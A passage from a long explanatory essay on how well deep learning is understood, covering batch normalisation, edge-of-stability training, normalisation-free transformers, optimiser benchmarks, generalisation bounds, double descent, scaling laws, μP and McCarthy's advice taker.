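Rahimi's other main example was batch normalisation, a layer that makes training faster and more stable. According to lecture notes from the University of Toronto, Rahimi told the audience, "You sprinkle it between your layers". The notes describe normalisation as the canonical example of a design that researchers don't understand. Rahimi had also meant to say that batch normalisation works amazingly well, but left this out because of what the addendum calls stage panic.

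The operation itself is simple. For each neuron, the computer takes the values that the neuron produces across a batch of training examples, and calculates their mean μ and variance σ². It then replaces each value x with

γ · (x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β,

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and training adjusts γ and β like any other parameters. Take the values 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their mean is 5 and their standard deviation 2.24, so before γ and β come in they turn into −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Now suppose that a change in an earlier layer doubles all four values and adds 10. They become 14, 18, 22 and 26, but the normalised values are the same as before.

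Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy offered an explanation when they introduced batch normalisation in 2015. Every training step changes all the layers at once, so each layer has to learn from inputs whose distribution keeps changing. They called this internal covariate shift and argued that batch normalisation speeds up training by reducing it.

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) objected in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* that Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation of batch normalisation was speculation presented as explanation. Ioffe and Szegedy had never specified how to measure the change in distribution, so nobody could say whether the claim was true, but other researchers repeated it as a well-known fact. Statisticians already used "covariate shift" for something else, a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between inputs and labels unchanged. By 2018, however, the batch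 normalisation paper was the first Google Scholar result for the phrase.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested this explanation. They trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with and without batch normalisation. In a third version, they added random noise to every value just after the normalisation layers, and changed the mean and spread of the noise at every training step. This made the inputs to the following layers even less stable than in the network without normalisation. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalisation, and much better than the one with none, though it should have trained badly if stable inputs explained the benefit. When the same noise was added to the unnormalised network, it didn't train at all.

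Santurkar and colleagues also measured the shift that training itself causes, which a defender of the 2015 account could argue is different from random noise. They compared the slope for a layer's weights before and after updating the earlier layers. A larger difference between the two meant more shift. Networks with batch normalisation often showed more of this shift than networks without it, but still trained better. A 25-layer network without activation functions showed almost no shift until the researchers added batch normalisation.

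Together, the two experiments undermine most of the original explanation. Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the loss surface smoother. With batch normalisation, the slope changed much less along the downhill direction than without it, by nearly a factor of 100 early in training. When the slope changes less, training can safely take bigger steps. They also tried other ways of rescaling the values, which trained about as well and gave a similarly smooth surface, even though the distributions shifted more than in a network with no normalisation.

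A paper from the same year by Nils Bjorck and colleagues emphasised the larger steps themselves. The blog post *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2024), a partial attempt to reproduce it, quotes the paper's finding that when training without batch normalisation starts to fail, a few values deep in the network explode. People avoid this with a small step size, which slows progress wherever the surface is flat, as it did for y in the two-number problem.

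### The edge of stability

Three years later, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) cast doubt on the smoothness account in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* by measuring curvature throughout training. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes the slope from all the training data at every step, and tracked the sharpness, the greatest curvature of the loss in any direction.

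On the curve ½ax² the curvature never changes, so a step size is either safe or unsafe from the start. In neural networks, Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness keeps rising as long as training is stable. Eventually it reaches 2 divided by the step size. The weights then begin to swing more and more widely, as x does when the step is too large, and the loss jumps. On a simple curve the loss would keep growing without limit, but in a network it soon starts falling again. From then on the sharpness stays at or slightly above 2 divided by the step size, while the loss goes up and down from step to step but falls in the long run. Cohen and colleagues called this the edge of stability.

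They also cut the step size partway through a run, which raises the limit. The sharpness immediately rose again and stopped at the new limit, so only the instability seems to have kept it from rising earlier.

An engineer could avoid the edge by taking very small steps, but training would then take many more of them. Cohen and colleagues simulated training an image network with batch normalisation in infinitely small steps, and its sharpness rose from about 6 to 2,228. Staying stable throughout would require a step size below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, the same network finished training in 329 steps. The limit on sharpness at that step size is 12.5, so the network must have followed a much flatter route.

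This is stronger evidence of makers' ignorance than the two-layer problem. Many mathematical guarantees for gradient descent assume that the sharpness stays below the limit, and some imply that the loss falls at every step. Here, neither the assumption nor the steady fall in loss holds at any practical step size. Standard advice was also to set the step size to 1 divided by the current sharpness. When Cohen and colleagues followed that rule, training was slower than with a fixed step size that soon became unstable. They could not explain why the sharpness rises or what keeps the swings from growing.

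On the other hand, they found a regularity that fits into a short formula and holds across many kinds of network, using the sort of plain experiment that Rahimi and Recht had asked for. Its main limitation is that engineers rarely train on the full dataset at every step. With small random batches, large steps still lead to flatter regions, but the sharpness doesn't settle at a value that anyone can predict from the settings.

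If the step size alone determines where the sharpness ends up, batch normalisation can't be lowering it. Cohen and colleagues trained an image network with and without batch normalisation at the same step sizes, and the sharpness settled at the same limit in both. They also measured the change in slope along the direction of travel, as Santurkar and colleagues had done, and again found no advantage from normalisation. In one of the 2018 comparisons, Santurkar and colleagues had measured this change over a distance thirty times the length of an actual training step, and the difference disappeared over the actual length.

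Part of the smoothness account may still be right. Cohen and colleagues themselves suggest that if normalisation smooths the loss surface further ahead than the current step reaches, this could explain why people can choose larger steps. But the option of a larger step can't explain why, in their experiments, the network with batch normalisation also trained faster than the one without it at every step size tried.

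### Transformers without normalisation

Most of today's language models are transformers, a type of network that usually contains layer normalisation. Layer normalisation uses the same formula as batch normalisation, but takes the mean and variance over the numbers that represent a single token (a word or piece of a word), not over a batch. By 2025 almost every modern network had some kind of normalisation layer, and researchers widely regarded these layers as indispensable.

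In *Transformers without Normalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) plotted the outputs of normalisation layers against their inputs. In the deeper layers, the points formed an S-shaped curve. About 99% of the values lay in the straight middle part, and the layer squashed the few extreme ones towards the rest. They then replaced each normalisation layer with γ · tanh(αx) + β, where tanh is a fixed S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, and α is learned during training. This formula uses no mean or variance. Yann LeCun, who had rejected the charge of alchemy in 2017, is a co-author of the paper.

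The replacement worked as well as the original in most of their tests. A vision transformer reached 82.5% accuracy on ImageNet with it, against 82.3% with normalisation. Language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters ended with practically the same loss with either method, although the researchers had to tune the starting value of α for these models. When they removed the squashing and kept only the scaling, training collapsed. They also found that α follows the inverse of the values' standard deviation during training, so the network learns part of what the normalisation layer used to calculate.

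Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, then tested which properties such a function needs by changing one at a time. Training failed when they shifted the curve two units up, down or sideways, flattened it for three units on each side of zero, or let it grow too fast for large inputs. Curves that rose and then fell lowered accuracy by one or two points. Their best function, a slightly different S-curve, reached 82.8% accuracy on ImageNet. It fitted the training data less closely than normalisation did, so its advantage was in generalisation.

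These results rule out any explanation in which transformers need to compute the mean and variance. But they may not apply to the puzzle Rahimi raised. In preliminary tests, Zhu and colleagues found that the tanh layer was a poor substitute for batch normalisation in older image networks. Layer and batch normalisation may therefore work for different reasons, even though their formulas are nearly the same.

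Researchers used normalisation for years, relying on an explanation that failed when tested, and the explanation that replaced it is disputed. Zhu and colleagues list several other proposals, including that normalisation stabilises gradients, makes the starting weights matter less, or adjusts the learning rate automatically. This is good evidence that the people who made these methods didn't understand why they worked, but not that the methods can't be explained, since the first serious test came after only three years and needed no new theory. The failed explanation also remains in use. In December 2025, Chen and colleagues still gave a reduction in internal covariate shift as a reason for centring the curve on zero.

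### Tuning mistaken for progress

Batch normalisation certainly works, whatever the reason. With many other published methods, it is less clear that the method caused the improvement. Lipton and Steinhardt cite a study by Melis and colleagues, which found that a series of gains researchers had attributed to new network designs came from better hyperparameter tuning. With equal tuning, the LSTM scored best, though this design for handling sequences had hardly changed since 1997. Lipton and Steinhardt also complain that papers often introduce several changes at once without testing them separately, so readers can't tell which one helped.

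Chance can add to the problem even when everyone tunes equally, because the method with the highest score has often been lucky. *Winner's Curse?*, a 2018 workshop paper by D. Sculley, Rahimi and others, takes its title from a term in the study of auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

Suppose that twenty methods are equally good, and that each measured score differs from the true one by random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. (A test of 6,400 questions produces about that much noise for a model that gets 80% right.) The highest of twenty independent draws lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring method will look about 0.9 points better than it is. With a hundred methods, the overestimate grows to 1.25 points. It is smaller when the methods answer the same questions, because some of the noise is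 shared, but only a new set of questions removes it.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured something similar in language models. They used automatic search to find good prompts for eleven models on mathematics and law questions, then compared ways of reporting the result. Reporting the best candidate's score gave figures 1 to 3 points above their reference value on average. This gap overstates the effect of luck, because the reference weights all the candidates almost evenly and some prompts really are better than others. They also picked the winner on half of the questions and scored it on the other half, averaging over ten random splits. This gave scores 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than reporting the best candidate's score, and that difference is a better, though still rough, estimate of the winner's curse.

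The clearest case of unequal tuning concerns optimisers, the rules for updating a network's weights at each step of training. Language model developers have long used AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. A faster optimiser would save a lot of money, because the training it speeds up accounts for most of the cost of a large model. Several papers have claimed that their optimisers reach the same loss in half the time, and one claimed a threefold speed-up.

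Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested eleven optimisers, including AdamW, on language models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For each optimiser they changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that clearly lowered the loss, and repeated this until no change helped. A complete search at 1.2 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so they tested only the leading candidates and extrapolated the settings from smaller models. They defined an optimiser's speed-up as the amount of training text AdamW would need to reach the same loss, divided by the amount that optimiser used.

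| Optimiser | Speed-up over AdamW claimed earlier | Speed-up found by Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2 | up to 1.4 in small models, about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters |
| Soap | 1.4 | up to 1.4 in small models, about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters |
| MARS | 2 | below 1.2 on average |
| Cautious AdamW | 2 | below 1.2 on average |
| Sophia | 2 | none of significance below 0.5 billion parameters |

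Much of the difference came from poorly tuned baselines. Many of the earlier papers had run AdamW with the settings published for GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Wen and colleagues made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of about 100 million parameters by changing only the learning rate. A paper that compared a well-tuned new optimiser with this baseline could therefore report a doubling in speed even if the new optimiser was no faster than a well-tuned AdamW. Using the same settings for both isn't fair either, because different optimisers can need different settings. Lion, for example, worked best when it shrank the weights about six times as strongly as AdamW did. Soap's inventors had tuned their baseline separately, and their claim came closest to the measured result.

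Sophia is an exception, because its inventors had properly tuned the learning rate for AdamW. Wen and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the code that supplied the training text, which did not shuffle it fully. AdamW works best at a much lower learning rate when the text is poorly shuffled. With proper shuffling, most of Sophia's advantage disappeared. Theory about optimisers would not have revealed this, but a careful experimenter could find it by changing one thing at a time.

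These results support Huszár's complaint about loose testing more than the charge of alchemy, since researchers can measure how fast an optimiser is without knowing why it works.

Some of the progress was real. On small models, the consistently fastest optimisers were those that adjust a layer's weights together as a matrix, whereas AdamW scales each weight's step separately. Even a speed-up of 1.1 times would save about 9% of the training text. But at 1.2 billion parameters the lower loss no longer brought better scores on other tasks, and Wen and colleagues did not test anything larger. They extrapolate that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. The developers of Kimi K2, a far larger model, nevertheless trained it with a variant of Muon. That may have been the right choice, but it is hard to tell without an equally well-tuned AdamW run at that size.

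## What theory now explains and predicts

Researchers know more about deep learning than they did in 2017, when Rahimi and Recht compared it to alchemy. How much more depends on whether one wants a theory to provide explanations, predictions or guarantees. An explanation identifies the causes of a result, and therefore what would have changed it. A prediction states the result of a measurement before anyone makes it. A guarantee is a theorem that, under certain assumptions, the error will stay below some figure, often with a stated probability.

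A theory can provide explanations, predictions or guarantees without providing all three. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023), a collection of interviews, the researcher Preetum Nakkiran gives the example of Boyle's law, which described how gases behave long before physicists could justify it. The theory of evolution explains a great deal but makes few exact predictions. Researchers call a guarantee vacuous if it is true but useless, such as the guarantee that a classifier's error rate will not exceed 100%.

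### Fitting random labels

The textbook explanation of generalisation relied on capacity, the range of functions a learner can choose from. Suppose a learner picks one rule from a fixed list of N rules, using n training examples. With 95% probability, its error on new examples from the same source is at most its training error plus √((ln N + ln 20)/2n). For 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples, this margin is 2.2 percentage points. With so few rules and so many examples, luck is unlikely to make any rule look much better than it is.

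For a network with 1.65 million weights, each stored in 32 bits, the list has about 2 to the power of 53 million entries. With 50,000 training images, the margin is about 1,900 percentage points. A defender of the capacity explanation could reply that gradient descent reaches only a small part of this list, so the network's effective capacity is much lower.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, including Recht, tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), a year before Recht's alchemy speech. They trained image networks on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and then with random labels, without retuning any hyperparameters. Random labels bear no relation to the images, so a network can fit them only by memorising them. The table gives the results for two networks trained without any of the usual measures against overfitting.

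| Network | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (1.65 million weights) | correct | 100% | 85.8% |
| Inception | random | 100% | 9.8% |
| Plain network with one hidden layer (1.2 million weights) | correct | 100% | 50.5% |
| Plain network | random | 99.3% | 10.6% |

A neural network learned 95% of about a million random labels on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, so guessing would get only about 0.1% right. These networks therefore have enough effective capacity to memorise the whole training set, and low capacity can't explain why they do well on real labels.

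The usual measures against overfitting don't explain it either. Two of them, randomly cropping the images and penalizing large weights, together raised Inception's test accuracy by only about three points, to 89.1%. Size doesn't explain it, since the two networks in the table have similar numbers of weights and both fit the correct labels perfectly, but one is far better on new images.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that none of this refutes the classical theorems. A learner needs limited capacity to have a guarantee that holds for every possible source of data, but a learner without that guarantee may still do well on the data it is given. The experiment removed an explanation, and for a time researchers had no agreed replacement. This gap is good evidence of makers' ignorance, stronger than the examples in Rahimi's speech.

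### Double descent

The textbooks also taught that a model can be too big. As it grows, its test error should fall while it learns real patterns, then rise as it starts to fit noise. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed that if the model keeps growing, the error can fall again, even below its earlier minimum, a pattern called double descent. The error peaks between the two descents, where the model is just large enough to fit every training example exactly.

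A case with an exact formula shows how this can happen. There are 100 training examples whose labels are pure noise with variance 1, so the best prediction is always zero. Each example consists of d independent random numbers from a standard bell curve. Least squares fits a weighted sum of these numbers to the labels, using the smallest weights if many sets fit perfectly. On new examples, this fit adds an average squared error of d/(99 − d) when d is at most 98, and 100/(d − 101) when d is at least 102.

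| Number of weights | Error added on new examples |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

With 100 weights, exactly one setting fits all the labels, and it usually needs some huge weights, which ruin predictions for new examples. With 1,000 weights, infinitely many settings fit perfectly. The one with the smallest weights still reproduces every noisy training label, but it spreads the noise so thinly across the weights that the noise hardly affects predictions for new examples.

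The same spreading would also dilute a real pattern, unless the pattern lay along directions in which the data vary a lot. Large models are therefore safe only when the real patterns in the data stand out from the noise.

Belkin and colleagues found double descent in neural networks, but also in random forests, which average many decision trees, and in random feature models, the method for which Rahimi and Recht had won their prize. Physicists had described double descent by 1989.

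### A preference for simple solutions

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that researchers should never have found any of this surprising. On this account, a learner can have an enormous list of functions as long as it prefers the simple ones among those that fit the data, a preference Wilson calls a soft inductive bias.

Wilson's example is a polynomial, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + …, that runs up to a very high power of x, with a penalty on each weight that grows with the power. If the data lie on a straight line, the fit uses only the first two weights and leaves the others at zero, because that keeps the penalty smallest. If the labels are random, it uses the high powers to pass through every point. So this polynomial, like Inception, can memorise noise and still generalise well from orderly data. Wilson also repeated the experiment of Zhang and colleagues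 on partly random labels with a Gaussian process, a much older statistical method, and found the same behaviour.

Nobody adds such a penalty to a neural network on purpose, so the preference for simple solutions must come from somewhere else. Wilson thinks gradient descent contributes less to it than many researchers suppose, and cites a study in which researchers drew weights at random until a set gave a low training loss. The resulting networks did about as well on new data as networks trained in the ordinary way. Wilson suggests instead that simple solutions tend to be flat, meaning that small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. In a large network, flat solutions take up far more of the space of possible weights than other solutions do, so almost any search is likely to find one. But Wilson says it is an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger preference for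 simple solutions.

A theorem also supports the argument. It replaces ln N in the formula for the margin with K ln 2, where K is the number of bits in the shortest description of the trained network, in a coding scheme chosen before looking at the data. The margin then no longer depends on the length of the list. Nobody can calculate K, but the size of any compressed file of the network gives an upper limit on it.

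This version distinguishes real labels from random ones. Fifty thousand random labels from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits, and a network that reproduces them can almost never be described in fewer. The margin is at least 107 percentage points, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be for random labels. A network that has learned real patterns may compress much further. To bring the margin down to 10 points, its description would have to shrink to about 180 bytes, whereas Inception's weights occupy 6.6 million.

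Researchers have come close to compression on this scale. Wilson reports that Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used a related bound to show that, with at least 95% probability, a network with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. Inception's measured error was 14.2% when it was trained without techniques to prevent overfitting, so the bound is close enough to real performance to be useful.

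Sterkenburg and colleagues object that explanations of generalisation now rely on the word "simplicity" where they used to rely on a theorem. The classical theorems connect the capacity of a whole class of functions to generalisation, whatever the data are like. How simple a single function is, however, depends on the language used to describe it. If we plot the falling stone's time against height, the fitted line is straight and the law of free fall is a curve. If we plot time against the square root of height instead, the law becomes straight and the fitted line becomes a curve. A bound based on compression is small only if the coding scheme suits the data, and the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

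They consider three ways to fill the gap. The first is to assume that the world is simple, which they find hard to believe as a general claim. The second is that the patterns could come partly from people, who collect and sort data in ways that make it orderly. The third is that the preference for simple functions might suit only some subjects, so the argument would have to be made separately for each one.

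Wilson's account removes the apparent paradox, and the theorem holds whether or not the data are simple. But its guarantee applies only after someone has trained the network, compressed it and calculated the margin. The theorem doesn't explain why training on photographs produces a network that compresses so well. Wilson's answer is that real data and neural networks both tend to be simple, which is probably true but is an observation that itself needs explaining.

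### Guarantees for language models

Guarantees become much weaker for language models. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that classical bounds can be vacuous even when engineers leave the model unchanged and only search for a good prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰ possible 20-token prompts. If an engineer picks one using 100 examples, the margin is 105 percentage points. The paper studies the remedy Wilson recommends, a prior that favours some prompts over others before the search begins.

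Researchers usually measure the loss on a language model's own predictions in bits per token, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Guessing evenly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 15.62 bits. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) derives an upper bound of 14.84 bits for the smallest GPT-2. For Gemma-2B, which has two billion parameters, the bound is 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for guessing. When the GPT-2 bound was calculated from a smaller sample of text, it rose to about 20 bits, which is vacuous because it exceeds the loss from guessing.

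The theorem guarantees that GPT-2 predicts tokens at least as well as a uniform guess among about 29,000 of them. A model that did no better would write gibberish. The guarantee improves on capacity-based bounds, which are vacuous for models like GPT-2, but it captures almost none of what makes a language model useful.

Narrower guarantees can be tighter. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) proves bounds for a hate speech classifier built by training a new final layer on a language model, and they are reasonably close to the measured generalization gap. They cover what the new layer learned from a set of tweets, not how the underlying model learned English. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies training in which a computer can check the model's answers.

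### Networks simple enough to solve

A guarantee must hold even in unlucky cases, so it is usually much weaker than the results seen in practice. Other researchers have given up guarantees and try to calculate what training typically does, as physicists calculate the typical behavior of a gas. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) brings much of this work together.

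Deep linear networks are the best-understood case. They have several layers but no activation functions, like the two-layer network in Rahimi's demonstration. Their output is a linear function of their input, but training is still complicated because the weights of different layers multiply one another. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues solved the equations of training exactly, under certain assumptions about the inputs and the starting weights, and found that these networks learn strong patterns before weak ones.

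A small example shows why. Suppose the data contain two separate patterns with strengths 4 and 1, and the network represents each pattern by the product of two weights, one in each layer. Training should bring each product up to the strength of its pattern. All the weights start at about 0.03, so both products start at 0.001. The slope for each weight is proportional to the other weight in its product, so the two change slowly while they are small and speed each other up as they grow. With very small steps, a product p grows at the rate 2p(s − p), where s is the strength of the pattern. After 1.5 units of training time (the step size multiplied by the number of steps), the network has learned 98% of the strong pattern and only 2% of the weak one. A network with a single layer would have learned 78% of both.

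This explains the order of learning as well as predicting it, because it derives the order from the multiplication of layers. It also helps explain Rahimi's puzzle, because a network can look as if it has stopped learning while weak patterns are still growing. Simon and colleagues report that ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones. If noise mostly shows up as weak patterns, this tendency could partly explain why they generalise. However, nobody has a comparably general solution for networks with activation functions.

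### Lazy and rich training

Mathematicians can also simplify a network by letting its width, the number of neurons in each layer, grow without limit. The network's behavior then depends on how they scale its output.

Suppose the last layer adds up the signals of n neurons and divides by √n, which keeps the output at a sensible size when the weights are random. To change the output by 1, training can move each of the last layer's weights by about 1/√n in the helpful direction, because n changes of that size, divided by √n, add up to 1. With 10,000 neurons, each weight moves by only 0.01. In an infinitely wide network, the weights hardly move but the output still changes as much as training requires, which researchers call lazy training.

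If the last layer divides by n instead, each weight has to change by about 1 to have the same effect. The neurons then change what they respond to, which researchers call rich training, or feature learning.

An experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce shows that the scale of a network's output can affect how much its weights change during training. They trained a network of 200 neurons to imitate a network of three. The loss fell both when they multiplied the output by 0.1 and when they multiplied it by 30. With 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the directions used by the three neurons, while with 30 they stayed almost where they had started.

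Lazy training is easier to analyse. It amounts to a kernel method, the kind of model that Rahimi and Recht's random features were designed to approximate. The network's design determines the similarity measure that the method uses. Theorists can use that measure and the structure of the data to predict the average test error quite accurately. But a lazy network doesn't learn new features, and the theory tends to overestimate how much data real networks need. Theorists have made progress on the rich case too, mostly for small networks and artificial data.

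### Scaling laws

The most successful predictions in deep learning came from measurement. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the test loss of language models falls along a smooth curve as the computation, the data or the size of the model grows. The curve is a power law. In terms of computation C, a common form is

loss = L₀ + k · C^(−a),

where L₀ is a floor that no amount of computation gets below, k and a are constants fitted to measurements, and the rest of the loss is called reducible.

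With a = 0.05, ten times the computation multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. If the floor is 1.8, a loss of 3.0 falls to about 2.87. A hundred times the computation removes about 21% of the reducible loss, and halving it takes 2²⁰ times the computation, or about a million times. A developer can fit the curve to a series of cheap models and estimate the loss of an expensive one before paying to train it.

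A scaling law of this kind predicts without explaining, much as Boyle's law once did. Researchers have proposed several explanations, including the number of dimensions in which the data really vary and the way tasks divide into common and rare skills. But Simon and colleagues admit that no theory can reliably predict the exponent for a realistic model from its data and design, so researchers have to train models to measure it.

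A scaling law is therefore a fitted curve, like the line through the two drop times. It has held over a far wider range than anyone had reason to expect, but without a theory nobody can calculate where it will stop holding. Loss is also only one measure of a model, and Wen and colleagues found with their optimisers that a lower loss didn't always bring better scores on other tasks.

### Settings that carry over

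Theory's clearest practical success is in choosing hyperparameters, such as step size. A developer can try hundreds of step sizes on a small model but not on a large one, and the best step size usually changes as the network gets wider.

Part of the reason is that a neuron in a layer of width n adds up n products, and Adam moves all the weights by roughly the same amount, η. If they all move in the helpful direction, the sum changes by about n times η, so doubling the width doubles the effect of each step. Dividing the step size by the width cancels this. Greg Yang and colleagues worked out such corrections for every layer and for the starting weights. They asked which choices let an infinitely wide network keep learning features without its values growing without bound, and called the answer the maximal update parameterization, or μP.

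Suppose a developer finds that a step size of 0.004 works best for the middle layers of a network 256 neurons wide. For a network 8,192 neurons wide, μP divides that step size by 32, the ratio of the widths, to get 0.000125. In tests on transformers, the best step size fell steadily with width under the usual set-up but stayed nearly the same under μP, which has these corrections built in.

This result both explains and predicts, and engineers can use it. It comes closer than anything else here to what Carnot did for steam engines, but its scope is modest. Engineers still have to search for the best settings on the small model, because the theory only covers how to transfer them to a larger one. Simon and colleagues also concede that the mathematics concerns infinite width and doesn't fully account for how well the method works at ordinary widths.

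### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues think results like these are the beginnings of a real theory, which they call learning mechanics. Just as mechanics in physics describes how forces move objects through space, learning mechanics would describe how data and the training procedure move a network through the space of its possible weights.

Their case rests on five kinds of evidence. Some simplified networks have exact solutions. Limits such as infinite width make large networks tractable. Overall quantities, such as the loss, follow simple laws. Theorists are learning to separate the effects of different hyperparameters. Finally, different systems often behave similarly. For example, image generators with quite different designs produced nearly identical pictures when researchers gave them the same random noise.

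They also argue that deep learning is unusually easy to study by experiment. A biologist has to infer what happens inside a cell, but anyone who trains a network can record every weight at every step, and the equations of training are known exactly. In their view, networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because information about them is hidden.

They answer several objections:

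- *Theorists have tried for decades and failed.* Deep learning has worked well only recently, so there is far more to measure now and there are more people to measure it. Other sciences also took decades.
- *The theory covers toys, not language models.* Theories of small parts can be useful before anyone has a theory of the whole, as scaling laws and μP show.
- *What matters is how a model behaves, and equations about weights won't reveal that.* A model needs study at several levels, as an animal does. Learning mechanics would be the physics, research on the mechanisms inside trained networks the biology, and research on behaviour the psychology.
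- *The secret lies in the data, not the network.* A theory has to cover both.
- *AI will work it out before people do.* Theory is useful already, people will probably work alongside AI for some time, and anyone who oversees AI systems will need a theory that people can follow.

The reply about toys is only partly convincing, because scaling laws came from measurement, not theory. The reply about data is right, but it requires a theory of the data that explains what photographs or English sentences have in common that makes them learnable. Simon and colleagues list this among their unsolved problems.

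They also admit that theory plays little part in the daily practice of deep learning, and that it is unclear why Adam and Muon train language models better than plain gradient descent does. They say researchers have worked out what keeps the swings at the edge of stability from growing, but not why the sharpness rises. Although they are far more optimistic about theory than most of their colleagues, they write that the training and use of large models "remains more alchemy than science", which is close to what Rahimi said in 2017.

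The most detailed published response is *Quick Paper Review*, which a writer called LawrenceC posted on the forum LessWrong. LawrenceC found the paper more convincing that some theory will exist than that the theory will be broad or useful. Most of the work so far has explained facts that experimenters already had. The exception is μP, but LawrenceC thought engineers could have found its rules by experiment or from a toy model. The engineers LawrenceC had talked to did not find academic theory useful for language models. LawrenceC also objected that learning mechanics is not meant to show what any particular network has learned, so it could not be used to audit one.

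In the comments, a reader argued instead that if sophisticated theories of training explain so little about language models, the answer probably lies in the data. LawrenceC replied that the random-label experiment had shown this in 2016. The same network generalises from real labels but not from random ones, so any theory of generalisation has to refer to what the network is learning. Within days LawrenceC posted a follow-up titled *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*.

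The review is fair about language models but a little harsh on μP. An explanation of a rule can still have value even if someone could have found the rule by trial and error. Carnot's theory was valuable even though engineers had already improved steam engines without it.

Experts disagreed about this when Goldblum and colleagues interviewed them in 2023. Wilson said the real crisis was a failure to acknowledge progress. Zachary Lipton, who had criticised the explanation of batch normalisation, said theory had not caught up even with the deep learning of 2014. But Lipton also thought people were too kind to the older methods, which worked on complicated data only after engineers had designed suitable features by hand. Nobody had a satisfying theory of that step either. A network learns its own features, so that step is now part of the algorithm, and the lack of theory is easier to notice.

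Others want a different kind of theory. Gavranović (2024), in *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning*, also places the field in its alchemical stage and complains that it has no periodic table of network designs. The thesis uses category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things fit together, to describe networks and their training in one language. This might bring order to the many designs in use, but it would not by itself predict how well a given design will perform.

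### Averages over familiar data

All the bounds described here assume that new examples come from the same source as the training examples. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature, and set it aside because the puzzle of generalisation arises even if it holds. Scaling laws usually describe the loss on held-out text of the same kind as the training text, and μP keeps training stable but doesn't take into account where people will use the model.

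Nguyen contrasts deep learning with physics. The regularities of deep learning typically hold only in closely related settings, while a physical law found in one place applies in another. For example, the gravity that pulls a stone to the ground also keeps the Moon in its orbit.

The results also describe average error. Suppose 1% of the photographs in the training distribution were taken at night, and a classifier gets every one of them wrong. If it is also wrong on about 4% of the daylight photographs, its overall error is about 5%. A guarantee that the error is at most 6% would be correct, and so would a scaling law that predicted 5%. But if someone uses the classifier where half the photographs are taken at night, its error will be about 52%.

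## Whether an intelligent system needs knowledge written into it

A driver who has only seen lorries by day will usually recognise one at night, presumably because the driver knows that darkness changes how a lorry looks but not what it is. A classifier trained only on photographs may lack this knowledge, and the second form of the critique blames that lack for failures such as not recognising a lorry at night. For several decades, many AI researchers thought the remedy was to write the knowledge in by hand.

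### A program that takes advice

McCarthy (1958), in *Programs with Common Sense*, proposed a program called the advice taker, which would solve problems by deducing sentences from other sentences. In his example, someone sitting at a desk at home wants to get to the airport. The program starts with premises like these, which McCarthy wrote in logical notation:

1. I am at the desk. The desk and the car are at home.
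2. Home and the airport are in the county.
3. If one thing is at a second, and the second is at a third, then the first is at the third.
4. Home is walkable, so I can walk between any two places in it.
5. The county is drivable, so if I am at the car, I can drive from there to any place in the county.

The program deduces from the first and third premises that I am at home, and from the fourth that I can walk to the car. It deduces from the fifth that once I am at the car, I can drive to the airport. Since I want to be at the airport, its first command is to walk to the car.

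The knowledge is separate from the part that draws conclusions, now usually called the inference engine, as in Brachman and Levesque's second colour program. Anyone can therefore change the plan by changing a sentence. If the car is at the station instead of at home, the program finds no plan, because no premise lets me get to the station. If someone then adds that the county is walkable, the program may well conclude that I should walk to the airport.

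McCarthy wanted machines to learn from experience as well as people do, and argued that before a program can learn something, "it must first be capable of being told it". Arthur Samuel's checkers program already learned by adjusting numerical weights, but McCarthy thought no existing method could discover an abstract principle of the game. One could search among neural networks for better behaviour, but a small change in an idea doesn't correspond to a simple change in a network's connections. He compared such a search to altering a blueprint at random, which usually produces parts that don't fit together.

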